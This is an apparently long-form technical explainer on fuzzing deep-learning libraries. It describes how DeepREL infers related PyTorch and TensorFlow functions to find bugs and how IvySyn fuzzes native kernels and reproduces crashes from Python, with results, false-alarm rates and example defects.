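DeepREL next needs code that calls the target with the source's arguments. It compares every argument of the source with every argument of the target and gives each possible link a weight. It then chooses the links with the largest total weight, using each argument at most once. This is a standard problem called maximum-weight bipartite matching. The weight of a link between argument a of the source and argument b of the target is the sum of three similarities, each at most 1:

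- Name: 1 − (edit distance between the names) / (length of the longer name)
- Type: (number of types recorded for both a and b) / (number of types recorded for a)
- Position: 1 − (difference between the positions) / (number of arguments in the longer list)

The edit distance is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into the other. Between "dim" and "dims" it is 1, so the name similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The type similarity depends on the direction. If a is always an integer and b can be an integer or a list, the score is 1, because b can take any value that a can. If a and b are swapped, the score is 0.5.

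The source splitting function, `vsplit`, takes two arguments, the tensor `input` and `indices_or_sections`, which is either the number of pieces or a list of places to cut. The target, `tensor_split`, takes the same two and an optional third, `dim`, which selects the dimension to cut along and defaults to 0. The links between the first two arguments of each function have the following weights.

| Argument of `vsplit` | Link to `input` of `tensor_split` | Link to `indices_or_sections` of `tensor_split` |
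|---|---|---|
| `input` | 3 | 1.9 |
| `indices_or_sections` | 1.1 | at least 2 |

The two `input` arguments have the same name, type and position, so their link has the maximum weight of 3. The link from `input` to `indices_or_sections` has a weight of 1.9, mainly because both can be tensors. PyTorch's *torch.tensor_split* accepts the number of pieces as a tensor. The weight is 1.1 in the opposite direction, where only one of the types recorded for `indices_or_sections` suits `input`. The link between the two `indices_or_sections` arguments has a weight of at least 2 from their name and position alone.

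Matching each argument to the one with the same name therefore gives a total of at least 5, while swapping them gives 1.9 + 1.1 = 3. DeepREL chooses the same-name matching and leaves `dim` at its default. This gives the pair `torch.vsplit(#1, #2)` and `torch.tensor_split(#1, #2, dim=0)`, where #1 and #2 stand for the recorded values.

DeepREL matches arguments with the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, which always finds the arrangement with the highest total weight. Taking the heaviest link first would also have worked in this example, but it can miss the best arrangement. Suppose the first argument of a source has weights of 2.0 and 1.9 with the target's two arguments, and the second has weights of 1.8 and 0.5. Taking the 2.0 link first leaves only the 0.5 link for the second argument, for a total of 2.5. The other arrangement gives 1.9 + 1.8 = 3.7.

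If a required argument has no partner, DeepREL gives up on matching arguments for that pair because it would have to try too many values. It leaves optional arguments without a partner at their defaults, which makes the call easy to write but restricts the test. For instance, when `tensor_split` is the target of `vsplit`, `dim` is always 0, so the pair cannot expose a defect that appears only when splitting along another dimension.

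DeepREL takes argument types from recorded calls, so a function without any has no types. The type similarity is then 0, and the link between the two `input` arguments has a weight of 2 instead of 3. Names and positions would still be enough to match `vsplit` with `tensor_split`, but they are weaker evidence for functions whose arguments have different names. The functions without recorded calls are also the ones DeepREL is meant to reach.

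### Templates for calls that need more than matching

Argument matching can only pass existing values from one function to another, but the target function sometimes needs a value that the source function never had. For example, TensorFlow's `tf.scatter_nd` places values in a tensor of zeros. Putting 9, 10, 11 and 12 at positions 4, 3, 1 and 7 of an eight-element tensor, counting from 0, gives [0, 11, 0, 10, 9, 0, 0, 12]. A related function, `tf.tensor_scatter_nd_add`, adds values to a tensor that the caller supplies. To get the same result from it, the caller must first create a tensor of eight zeros.

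The arguments of `scatter_nd` are `indices`, `updates` and `shape`, and none of them contains those zeros. Argument matching would probably match `indices` and `updates` to the arguments with the same names and use `shape` as the starting tensor. In the example, `shape` has a single element, 8, so it has no positions 1, 3, 4 or 7 and the call could not give the right result.

The documentation for `scatter_nd` says it is identical to the call `tf.tensor_scatter_nd_add(tf.zeros(shape, updates.dtype), indices, updates)`, in which `tf.zeros` creates the starting tensor with the right shape and data type. DeepREL searches the code in each function's documentation for calls to other functions and uses them as templates, replacing the argument names with recorded values. It tries these templates even when the target function is not among the source function's 10 nearest neighbours.

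DeepREL copies the code but ignores any conditions in the surrounding text. According to PyTorch's *torch.vsplit* page, `vsplit` is equivalent to `tensor_split` with `dim=0`, except that it raises an error if the caller gives a number of pieces that does not divide the first dimension evenly. The template contains the correct call but omits this exception.

### Phase 3: checking the relation on recorded inputs

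DeepREL then runs each pair on up to 100 valid inputs for the source, taken from FreeFuzz's database of recorded calls. In the paper's example, both splitting functions receive a tensor of shape (2, 2, 4) to split in two, and each should return two tensors of shape (1, 2, 4). DeepREL uses PyTorch's `allclose` to compare the results. This function allows for small rounding differences, so the test is slightly looser than the exact equality in the definition.

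If the results match on every input, DeepREL accepts the pair as value equivalent, as it does for `scatter_nd` and its template. Otherwise, it compares the statuses. The two pooling functions give different numbers but both succeed every time, so DeepREL accepts them as status equivalent. It rejects a pair that fails both tests.

All these inputs are valid for the source, so its status is always Success. Status equivalence at this stage therefore means only that the target accepts them too. It provides no evidence that the two functions reject the same invalid inputs, although the later fuzzing relies on that assumption.

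The exception for `vsplit` shows how a false relation can pass. If a tensor has seven rows and the caller asks for three pieces, `tensor_split` returns pieces of three, two and two rows, while `vsplit` raises an error. Valid inputs for `vsplit` never include an uneven split, so DeepREL would accept the pair however many of those inputs it checked. When the fuzzer later tries an uneven split, the two functions will behave differently, and someone will have to read the documentation to learn that the difference is intentional.

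Other false relations pass by chance. If two functions differ on 1 percent of inputs, the probability that they agree on 100 inputs chosen independently at random is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If they differ on 5 percent, the probability falls to 0.6 percent. But many functions have few recorded calls, and with only three random inputs, a pair that differs on 10 percent of inputs would pass 73 percent of the time. Recorded inputs are also not random. They come mostly from ordinary use, so functions that differ only on unusual inputs, such as empty tensors, will pass more often than they would with random inputs. False relations are less likely to pass as value equivalent than as status equivalent, because the target has to reproduce the source's results, not just finish normally.

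DeepREL can also discard a true relation because of a real bug. If two functions should always return the same result but the target crashes on one of the 100 inputs, DeepREL rejects the pair. If the target returns a wrong number instead, the pair fails the test for value equivalence, but DeepREL accepts it as status equivalent because both calls still succeed. It then compares only the statuses of the two calls and will not report the wrong number. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that bugs can cause such rejections and that this is hard to avoid. Tolerating one disagreement in 100 would keep more of the true relations but also accept more false ones.

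### Phase 4: fuzzing the pairs

For each source, DeepREL generates 1,000 new inputs by applying the mutation rules from *Free Lunch for Testing* to the recorded ones. It runs each input on both functions and reports a possible bug if value-equivalent functions return different results or status-equivalent functions end with different statuses. The research group's GitHub code, ise-uiuc's *DeepREL*, also defaults to 1,000 tests.

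In the paper's example, a mutation changes the number of pieces from 2 to 0. The target, `tensor_split`, raises an exception, but `vsplit` crashes. According to the PyTorch developers' note on the fix, *Fix hsplit vsplit dsplit crash when section is 0*, the crash came from calculating a remainder with a divisor of zero. `vsplit` probably calculated the remainder to check that the pieces would be equal, a check that `tensor_split` does not need. Python raises an exception on division by zero, so the crash suggests that the faulty check was in native code.

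FreeFuzz would have reported this crash without any comparison if it had called `vsplit` with zero pieces. The comparison adds evidence about what `vsplit` should have done, since `tensor_split` already treated a request for zero pieces as an error. But a comparison can miss the crash when the other function has the same defect. `hsplit` and `dsplit`, which cut along other dimensions, had it too and were fixed in the same repair. If DeepREL compared `vsplit` with `dsplit`, both would crash, and two crashes count as the same status. DeepREL therefore also has to look for crashes in each function separately.

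Comparing related calls is more useful when a memory error causes no crash, as when the invented `pick_row` read past the end of its table. If a related function checks the row number and raises an exception, the two statuses differ, and DeepREL can report the missing check without a sanitizer. If neither function has the check, DeepREL cannot detect the error from a pair that is only status equivalent.

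### How newly reached functions become sources

DeepREL repeats the four phases to reach more functions. If a borrowed input works on a target that had no recorded calls, DeepREL adds the successful call to its database and uses that target as a source in the next round. It does this even if the pair failed verification because the two results disagreed, since the valid input is still useful.

If the database contains calls to `vsplit` but none to `tensor_split`, DeepREL can call `tensor_split` with inputs from `vsplit` in the first round. In the second, it uses those inputs to call the 10 nearest neighbours of `tensor_split`, some of which may have been too different from `vsplit` to be among the candidates for `vsplit`. DeepREL stops when a round reaches no new functions, or after 10 rounds. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, it never needed more than 8 rounds for PyTorch. For TensorFlow,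 it either stopped within 8 rounds or reached only two new functions in the last round.

Each round tends to have fewer inputs. If a source has 100 recorded inputs and the target accepts 60 of them, only those 60 are available when the target becomes a source. If the next function accepts half of those, it has 30. The later relations therefore rest on less evidence, and the inputs are less varied. In the example above, every input that `tensor_split` took from `vsplit` divides evenly. When DeepREL tests the pair in the opposite direction, with `tensor_split` as the source, the false relation passes again, although a single recorded call with an uneven split would have rejected it.

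Deng and colleagues count a function as covered once it has run successfully in the verification phase, either as a source or as a target. A function can therefore count as covered after one successful call, even if DeepREL rejected all its relations and never fuzzed it. The loop cannot reach a function if every call taken from its neighbours fails, or if it has a required argument that neither matching nor a template can fill.

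## What DeepREL found, and where its inferred relations failed

### How many functions DeepREL reached

*Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* reports that DeepREL reached 2,973 functions in PyTorch 1.10 and TensorFlow 2.7, the latest stable releases at the time of the experiments. FreeFuzz had reached 1,158.

| Library | Functions in total | Reached by FreeFuzz | Reached by DeepREL | Value-equivalent pairs | Status-equivalent pairs |
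|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1,592 | 470 | 1,071 | 1,357 | 2,933 |
| TensorFlow | 6,381 | 688 | 1,902 | 5,132 | 3,676 |
| Both | 7,973 | 1,158 | 2,973 | 6,489 | 6,609 |

DeepREL made at least one successful call to two thirds of PyTorch's functions but only 30 percent of TensorFlow's, and it failed to reach 5,000 functions in all. It is hard to tell how much native code this left untested. Besides its 2,579 compatibility functions, TensorFlow has 1,339 in a module called `tf.raw_ops`, which gives programmers direct access to individual operations. For example, `tf.raw_ops.Pad` and `tf.pad` both add padding to a tensor. A fuzzer that calls only one of them has probably run the kernel behind the other too, so calling the second would increase the number of functions reached but perhaps test no new native code. Deng and colleagues list an eight-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory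 but no GPU, so these runs may not have tested any CUDA kernels.

DeepREL accepted 13,098 pairs of functions as related. FreeFuzz had already reached both functions in only 1,679 of these pairs. In 9,242 pairs, or 71 percent, the source function had no recorded calls of its own, so DeepREL had to check the relation on inputs borrowed in an earlier round.

### The bugs

DeepREL found 162 bugs, 121 in PyTorch and 41 in TensorFlow. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 106 as previously unknown and fixed 29 of those. They had rejected 7 reports, and the other 49 were pending. According to Deng and colleagues, FreeFuzz could have found only 9 of the 106 confirmed bugs, and CRADLE, Audee and LEMON could have found none. Sixty-two of the 106 involved at least one function that FreeFuzz had not reached.

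PyTorch's developers label their most urgent issues "high priority". Between November 23, 2021 and March 1, 2022, 170 issues had this label, and 23 of them (13.5 percent) came from DeepREL. This is good evidence that the developers took the reports seriously. The percentage doesn't measure DeepREL's share of all serious defects in PyTorch, because it leaves out those that nobody had reported.

Only 19 of the 106 confirmed bugs were crashes that a single function caused, and 18 of these were in PyTorch. FreeFuzz or DocTer could have recognised these crashes if they had generated the same inputs. The other 87 bugs were disagreements between related functions, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. In 35 of them, FreeFuzz had already reached both functions, so DeepREL's contribution was to compare the functions rather than to supply inputs for new ones. Deng and colleagues do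 not break the 87 down by language, so it is unclear how many were in native code.

The Java tool from Blasi, Gorla and colleagues' *MeMo* (2021) would have been a poor substitute for DeepREL's inference. The 45 relations it found in the two libraries could have led to at most 8 of the 106 confirmed bugs, and FreeFuzz could find 2 of those 8 on the same functions.

These counts cover only what DeepREL found, but other researchers have since measured what it misses. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* tested it on bugs that users had already reported. In *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*, Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that DeepREL rediscovered 1 of 11 defects within its scope.

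### False alarms

During fuzzing, 1,725 of the accepted pairs broke the relation that DeepREL had inferred for them. Deng and colleagues analysed them all and judged 530 to be false alarms, mostly because the relation had never been true.

| Relation | Pairs that disagreed | False alarms | False-positive rate | Rate in PyTorch | Rate in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value equivalence | 509 | 77 | 15.13% | 11.65% | 29.90% |
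| Status equivalence | 1,216 | 453 | 37.25% | 35.05% | 42.42% |
| Both | 1,725 | 530 | 30.72% | 27.43% | 39.78% |

The overall rate of 30.72 percent is a share of the pairs that disagreed, not of all the relations that DeepREL accepted. The other 11,373 pairs never disagreed, but some of their relations may also be false in ways that no input exposed. The 1,195 genuine disagreements came from far fewer bugs, presumably because one faulty function can disagree with many others.

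Status equivalence has the higher rate because a false relation passes its looser check more easily.

The rate also rises with the number of neighbours that DeepREL considers for each function, because more distant neighbours are less likely to be related to it. As an invented example, suppose that 6 of a function's 10 nearest neighbours are truly related to it, but only 2 of the next 10 are, and that verification accepts every true relation and one in five false ones. With 10 neighbours, DeepREL accepts 6 true relations and an average of 0.8 false ones, so about 12 percent are false. With 20, it accepts 8 true relations and an average of 2.4 false ones, so about 23 percent are false. Deng and colleagues observed the same tendency when they raised the number of neighbours from 5 to 20.

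More rounds also generally raise the false-positive rate, because the later relations rest on fewer inputs. The one exception was PyTorch with 5 or 10 neighbours, where the rate fell in the second round. By then DeepREL had reached many tensor methods, which do the same work as ordinary functions of the same name, and these pairs produced many genuine disagreements.

### A read outside the tensor

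One such pair exposed a memory error. PyTorch's *torch.kthvalue* returns the k-th smallest element of each row of a tensor. Programmers can write the call as `torch.kthvalue(input, k)` or `input.kthvalue(k)`, and DeepREL had accepted the two forms as value equivalent. It then called both to find the sixth smallest of five numbers. Neither call crashed or raised an exception, but they returned different results.

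Deng and colleagues found that the result could change from one run to the next because the function was reading memory outside the tensor. They warned that this might let users read data they should not see. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority and fixed it immediately. The fix, PyTorch's *[fix] add range check for `k` kthvalue_cpu (#68863)*, adds the missing check to the CPU function.

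The two forms of the call almost certainly run the same kernel, so DeepREL in effect compared a faulty function with itself. It reported the error only because the illegal read returned a different value in each call. A fuzzer that repeated each call would have had much the same chance of finding this bug. AddressSanitizer could have reported the illegal read even if the two results had matched.

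### A missing check

The bug in adaptive average pooling was deterministic. `AdaptiveAvgPool3d` and `AdaptiveMaxPool3d` let the caller choose the output size, and DeepREL had accepted them as status equivalent. When it ran both with an output size of −36 along one dimension and 0 along the other two, `AdaptiveMaxPool3d` raised an error about a negative dimension, while `AdaptiveAvgPool3d` finished normally. Deng and colleagues found that `AdaptiveAvgPool3d` did not check for negative sizes, and the developers have since added a check.

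Here the second function did provide independent evidence, because it had a check that the first lacked. FreeFuzz, which compares CPU and GPU results, would have missed the bug if the average version accepted negative sizes on both devices. A difference in status does not show which function is wrong, so someone still has to decide. In this case it was easy, since no tensor can have a dimension of size −36.

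### Who decides that a relation should hold

The third case was harder to judge. PyTorch's `torch.std_mean` returns the standard deviation and mean of a tensor, so one would expect its mean to equal the result of `torch.mean`. DeepREL found tensors for which the two means differed. Deng and colleagues considered this a bug, but the developers rejected the report, replying that the two functions are not expected to return the same mean.

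The developers' position makes some sense because rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) therefore warns that mathematically identical computations may not give identical results.

A tolerance absorbs only the small differences of this kind. PyTorch's documentation includes an example with a vector of two elements, each 10²⁰. Its length is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which a 32-bit float can represent. But the calculation squares the elements first, and 10⁴⁰ is too large, so the function returns infinity. A related function that avoided the squares would return the correct length, and a fuzzer comparing the two would detect a large difference even though both behave as documented.

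The developers may never have promised any of the relations DeepREL infers. Mathematics is a reasonable guide to what a function should return, but it does not settle how much error is acceptable or what should happen on inputs the developers never meant to support. People can disagree even about whether a crash is a bug. PyTorch's developers have called failed internal assertions "never acceptable". But they also warn that PyTorch's linear algebra functions may return non-finite values, raise an exception or cause a segmentation fault if the input contains infinity or NaN, because the external libraries these functions use come with no guarantees for such inputs. DeepREL would treat a segmentation fault there as a bug, while a developer could point to the warning.

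In practice, the developers decide which disagreements to fix. They rejected only 7 of the 113 reports they had decided on, so they usually agreed with Deng and colleagues. As in the `std_mean` case, the functions in the other six rejected reports did disagree, but the developers saw no need to change them. The false-positive rate probably excludes all seven reports, because it counts only disagreements that were not genuine.

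### When two names lead to one kernel

Comparing two functions does not reveal a consistent error in code that they share, as `tf.math.is_non_decreasing` and its compatibility version showed. In that case the shared code was in Python, but two functions can also share a kernel. To learn why libraries contain so many equivalent functions, Deng and colleagues collected 2,942 pairs in which the documentation of one function refers to the other, and sorted them by hand. Of these, 2,692 were value equivalent. In 1,828 of the equivalent pairs, all in TensorFlow, one function existed for backward compatibility. The remaining 864 existed for the following reasons.

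| Reason | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of programming | 460 | 349 | `torch.det` is another name for `torch.linalg.det` |
| Performance | 10 | 9 | `tf.parallel_stack` can be faster than `tf.stack` |
| Special cases | 10 | 10 | `tf.ragged.boolean_mask` extends `tf.boolean_mask` to tensors with rows of unequal length |
| Numerical stability | 1 | 4 | `torch.linalg.solve` is more stable than `torch.linalg.inv` |
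| Deprecation | 1 | 10 | `torch.linalg.qr` replaces `torch.qr` |

Of the 864 pairs, 809 (94 percent) exist to make programming easier. Many of these are aliases, or second names for the same function. For example, PyTorch's developers wrote in their note on one change, *torch.linalg.det (#53119)*, that `torch.linalg.det` contains the main implementation of the determinant and that `torch.det` is just an alias for it.

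Suppose the code behind both names had a fault that dropped minus signs. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has a determinant of 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, but both calls would return 2. The results would match for every matrix, so DeepREL would report nothing. For such a pair, its comparison is weaker than FreeFuzz's comparison of CPU and GPU results, because two aliases called on the same device run the same native code. The CPU and GPU kernels for an operation are separate code, though they may still share a mistake.

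This conclusion is inferred from Deng and colleagues' figures, and they do not draw it themselves. The figures do not show how many of DeepREL's 6,489 value-equivalent pairs share a kernel. The 864 pairs come from a search of the documentation, so they may not be typical of the pairs that DeepREL accepted. Some convenience functions also add checks or prepare arguments before they reach the shared kernel, and comparing them can reveal faults in that additional code, whether it is in Python or C++.

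The rates of disagreement weakly support the idea that many of TensorFlow's value-equivalent pairs are near-copies that run the same code. Only 97 of the 5,132 pairs disagreed during fuzzing (about 2 percent), compared with 412 of PyTorch's 1,357 (30 percent). But TensorFlow's rate may also be lower because the inputs triggered fewer faults there.

This weakness matters because wrong results are common. Li and colleagues cite a finding that more than 30 percent of the bugs reported to PyTorch's developers are functional, such as incorrect results.

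DeepREL can still find some faults in a kernel that two matched functions share. It reports crashes without comparing results, and it may detect a result that changes between runs, as in `kthvalue`. One of the functions may also match a third that runs different code, and comparing those two can expose the fault. DeepREL is most likely to miss a silent error that gives the same wrong answer every time.

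Pairs that use different methods are better suited to finding such errors. For example, a program can solve a system of linear equations by inverting a matrix and multiplying, or by calling `torch.linalg.solve`, and a mistake in one calculation need not affect the other. But disagreements between these pairs are harder to interpret. According to PyTorch's documentation, solvers and inverses may silently return incorrect results if a matrix is close to having no inverse, so a large difference between the two answers may come from the matrix rather than a bug.

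## 2022 to 2023: fuzzing the native code first and working back to Python

FreeFuzz, DocTer and DeepREL cannot find a defect in a kernel that no documented function reaches, and their results don't show how many such defects exist. IvySyn, released in 2022 by Neophytos Christou, Di Jin and three colleagues at Brown University and Columbia University, fuzzes the kernels directly. When a kernel crashes, IvySyn tries to write a Python call that causes the same crash. The crashes it could not reproduce this way are the best direct evidence of how often defects in native code are unreachable from Python.

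### The argument for typed functions

*Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017) describes an early attempt to fuzz TensorFlow's native operations. It revealed a few places where an error ended the whole program when the operation should have returned an error message. IvySyn later automated this fuzzing for more than a thousand kernels.

DocTer extracted argument types from the documentation, and Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python programs, normally needs a developer to write a harness for each function. Christou and colleagues argue that a fuzzer can read the types from the native code instead, and so needs no human help. The declaration of PyTorch's `cosine_similarity` kernel, for example, specifies two tensors, an integer and a floating-point number.

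Many of the resulting inputs still break rules on shape or value, but they pass the type checks and may reveal that the kernel is missing a check. Christou and colleagues expected that inputs made by randomly changing raw bytes would mostly fail the type checks.

### Wrapping the kernels

IvySyn finds kernels through the conventions developers follow when they add them. A TensorFlow kernel is a C++ class that derives from `OpKernel` and does its computation in a function called `Compute`. For PyTorch, IvySyn reads the list of operations in `native_functions.yaml`.

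It then edits the source code of each kernel before compiling the library. In the case of `cosine_similarity`, it renames the original function `do_cosine_similarity` and puts a new function, the wrapper, under the old name. Any code that calls `cosine_similarity` now runs the wrapper, which works as follows:

1. If IvySyn is already fuzzing a kernel, or has already fuzzed this one, the wrapper simply calls the original function.
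2. Otherwise, it passes the arguments it received, with their types, to the fuzzer.
3. It calls the original function repeatedly with new combinations of arguments and ignores any ordinary C++ exception.
4. It calls the original function once more with the arguments it received at the start, and returns the result.

Kernels can call other kernels, and without the check in step 1 each would start its own round of fuzzing. Step 4 lets the calling program continue as usual.

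IvySyn uses the library developers' own tests to call the wrapped kernels. A kernel may depend on settings that the library prepares beforehand, so a fuzzer that called it in isolation could cause failures unrelated to any defect. The tests call the library from Python in the normal way, so everything a wrapped kernel needs is in place when a test reaches it.

A crash in a kernel also ends the test, so IvySyn writes the number of each combination of arguments to a log file when trying it. After a crash, IvySyn can regenerate the arguments from the last number in the file. A separate program, the Watchdog, reruns the test until it finishes without a crash, so one faulty kernel does not keep IvySyn from fuzzing the others that the test calls.

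### Choosing arguments by type

Christou and colleagues chose which arguments to try by studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs (publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities) and PyTorch bug reports about memory errors. Many of the crashes came from very large or negative values, empty tensors and lists, or tensors with many dimensions. IvySyn builds a pool of such values for each type. The tensor pool includes some tensors with a dimension of size 0 and some with as many as 15 dimensions, and the string pool includes an empty string and one of 300 characters. IvySyn also adds the arguments from the developers' test, so some combinations are just the original arguments in a different order.

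IvySyn tries one combination after another until none are left or time runs out. If the pools held 20 tensors, 10 whole numbers and 10 floating-point numbers, `cosine_similarity` would have 20 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 40,000 combinations. It does not use coverage to choose among them.

Tensors with random dimension sizes caused the most crashes, 46 of the 135 that IvySyn reproduced from Python, while tensors filled with extreme values caused 25. Another 19 came from reordering the original arguments, which required no unusual values. Pools of values based on past bugs probably favour finding more bugs of the same kind, and Christou and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of values may suit TensorFlow and PyTorch better than other libraries.

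### Working back to Python

When a kernel crashes, the library's developers have to work out which Python function runs it and which arguments to that function will reach the kernel in the same harmful form. IvySyn does this for them. Both libraries build a table that connects bindings to kernels, and IvySyn uses it to look up the binding for the kernel that crashed. It converts each recorded C++ argument into its Python counterpart, rebuilding tensors from their type, shape and contents, and writes a short program that calls the binding. It then runs the program to see whether Python crashes too. IvySyn wrote all 135 of its successful programs in less than three seconds.

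One of them exposed a fault in `tf.raw_ops.EditDistance`, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The kernel calculates where in its output to write each result. It checked that this position was not past the end of the output, but did not check for negative positions, so it could write to memory before the start of the output. TensorFlow's developers have since added the missing check.

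These programs call the binding directly. A more familiar function built on the binding may reject the arguments that cause the crash, so some of these faults may never affect a program that uses only such functions. But `tf.raw_ops` is public, so calls to the public API can still trigger the TensorFlow crashes.

### What IvySyn found

Christou and colleagues tested TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, with up to 20 minutes for each kernel.

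| | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels in the library | 669 | 1,669 | 2,338 |
| Kernels wrapped | 539 | 901 | 1,440 |
| Kernels fuzzed | 412 | 747 | 1,159 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 | 184 |
| Crashes reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 | 135 |

IvySyn crashed a quarter of the TensorFlow kernels and 11 percent of the PyTorch kernels that it fuzzed. As a result, the developers of the two libraries fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVEs.

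The two crash rates are not a fair comparison of the libraries. According to Christou and colleagues, TensorFlow deliberately aborts when certain internal checks fail, while PyTorch does not. A failed check that counted as a crash in TensorFlow might therefore have gone unrecorded in PyTorch. Of the 86 crashes reproduced in TensorFlow, 56 were aborts, 26 were segmentation faults and 4 were arithmetic errors such as division by zero. PyTorch had 33 segmentation faults, 16 arithmetic errors and no aborts.

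Christou and colleagues reran 55 of the segmentation faults with AddressSanitizer to see how serious they were. The tool could not analyse another four, which were in GPU kernels. In 28 of the 55, the kernel had followed a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing, which ends the program but does not corrupt its data. The other 27 were illegal accesses elsewhere in memory, 22 reads and 5 writes. The team used the sanitizer only to sort crashes that IvySyn had already found, so the fuzzing itself would have missed an illegal read that caused no crash.

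### Comparison with Atheris

Atheris is built on libFuzzer and looks for inputs that reach new code in either Python or C++. Christou and colleagues used IvySyn to generate two versions of its harnesses. The first supplied the right number of arguments but let Atheris choose their types, and the second also supplied the types that IvySyn had recorded. They ran each fuzzer five times on 308 TensorFlow and 283 PyTorch kernels.

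| Fuzzer | Median crashes, TensorFlow | Median crashes, PyTorch | All five runs, TensorFlow | All five runs, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheris | 35 | 8 | 47 | 9 |
| Atheris with types | 59 | 17 | 64 | 18 |
| IvySyn | 71 | 23 | 80 | 25 |

Adding type information to Atheris raised its median number of crashes from 35 to 59 in TensorFlow and more than doubled it in PyTorch. Nothing else about the fuzzer changed, so this is good evidence for IvySyn's central idea.

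The evidence on speed is weaker. IvySyn finished the TensorFlow kernels in about 9 hours, while Atheris with types took about 85. But IvySyn stops when it has tried every combination, whereas Atheris can always generate another input and usually runs until its 20-minute limit. Christou and colleagues report that Atheris with types had found only 8 crashes by the time IvySyn had found 71. By then Atheris had used roughly an eighth of its total running time and found about an eighth of its eventual 59 crashes, so it was apparently finding crashes at a steady rate and had not yet reached most of the kernels.

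Atheris works from Python, so Christou and colleagues also limited the comparison to kernels that IvySyn could call from Python through a binding that led to exactly one kernel.

Atheris found 12 crashes that IvySyn missed. Eight depended on values that were not in IvySyn's pools. The other four, all in TensorFlow, came from arguments of the wrong type. IvySyn reads the types from the code, which makes most of its inputs more useful but prevents it from finding defects that only a wrongly typed argument can trigger.

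### Comparison with DocTer

To compare IvySyn with DocTer, Christou and colleagues chose 125 TensorFlow and 105 PyTorch kernels whose functions still matched DocTer's existing annotations. This time they counted only crashes reproduced from Python and ran each tool ten times. IvySyn found a median of 15 crashes in TensorFlow and 11 in PyTorch, compared with 12 and 7 for DocTer.

IvySyn and DocTer found quite different crashes. Over all ten runs, IvySyn alone found 19, DocTer alone found 11, and both found the other 14. Someone who ran just one of them would have missed at least a quarter of the 44 crashes.

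Part of the reason is that IvySyn cannot change every argument. TensorFlow treats some settings as attributes, which it stores in the kernel object when it creates the kernel. IvySyn changes only what TensorFlow later passes to `Compute`, so an attribute keeps the value that the developers' test gave it. For example, the `ksize` argument of `tf.nn.max_pool3d` is an attribute, so IvySyn could not have found the division by zero that DocTer caused by setting it to 0. A Python fuzzer can change attributes because callers pass them as ordinary arguments.

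DocTer also fills a tensor with different random numbers, while IvySyn repeats one value throughout. A kernel that fails only when two elements of a tensor differ would pass all of IvySyn's tests that use newly generated tensors.

### Crashes without a Python call

IvySyn failed to reproduce 49 of its 184 crashes from Python, for the following reasons.

| Reason | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
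| Python had no direct access to the kernel | 6 | 31 | 37 |
| The function was deprecated in Python | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| IvySyn could not rebuild complicated arguments | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| The crash did not occur in the standard package | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 17 | 32 | 49 |

Only the 37 crashes in the top row concern missing routes. They make up 20 percent of all the crashes, but 38 percent of those in PyTorch and 6 percent of those in TensorFlow. The six crashes with complicated arguments reflect a weakness in IvySyn, and a person might well be able to write the Python calls by hand. The four that did not occur in the standard package may depend on how the library is compiled, since Christou and colleagues had compiled their own copy.

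Some of the 37 defects may still be reachable from Python. IvySyn starts fuzzing a kernel only when one of the developers' tests runs it, and those tests call the library from Python. Some Python call must therefore have led to each of these kernels, presumably through another native function, since the kernels had no binding of their own. That function might always pass safe arguments, in which case no Python user could cause the crash, or it might pass on a harmful argument unchanged. IvySyn did not try these indirect routes.

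But the 37 also leave out the kernels that no test reached, and a kernel that even the library's own tests never run seems more likely than most to be unreachable from Python. The 20 percent figure is therefore a rough guide to the crashes that IvySyn found, and could be too high or too low for native defects in general. It does show that the problem is real, especially in PyTorch. A fuzzer that calls only documented functions would find these defects only if some other function happened to pass on the wrong arguments.

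### Kernels that IvySyn never tested

IvySyn fuzzed 1,159 of 2,338 kernels, or about half. It wrapped another 281 (127 in TensorFlow and 154 in PyTorch) but never fuzzed them because no developer test reached them.

IvySyn excluded 80 TensorFlow kernels because they use shared state, meaning data that several operations can read or change. Its method requires each call to be independent of the one before, and thousands of calls that altered shared data could cause failures that would never occur in practice. Another 50 TensorFlow kernels had an unusual structure.

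In PyTorch, IvySyn excluded 768 kernels. Many of these exclusions matter little. For example, 111 of the kernels differ from another kernel only in writing their result to a tensor the caller supplies, and 73 only in overwriting their input. But 181 had argument types IvySyn could not handle, 19 carried out complicated operations for recurrent networks, and IvySyn found no matching declaration in the code for 292. Christou and colleagues expect that more engineering would let IvySyn handle these.

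Fuzzing the native code first can also miss defects. IvySyn's design excludes the kernels most likely to have memory errors that depend on shared data, such as one operation using memory that another has released. These errors are a well-known kind of defect in C++.

### When a crash counts as a vulnerability

Researchers and library developers agree that these crashes are defects but disagree about which are security vulnerabilities. TensorFlow's developers have changed their position on this.

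An older version of TensorFlow's security policy counted any bug as a vulnerability if it made the library access memory that did not belong to it or exit uncleanly. The rule therefore covered aborts as well as memory errors. Of IvySyn's 39 CVEs, 22 were for aborts, all of them necessarily in TensorFlow. One was for `DeleteSessionTensor`, whose kernel assumed that its input had a certain shape and aborted the program if it did not. The developers fixed it by returning an "invalid argument" error instead.

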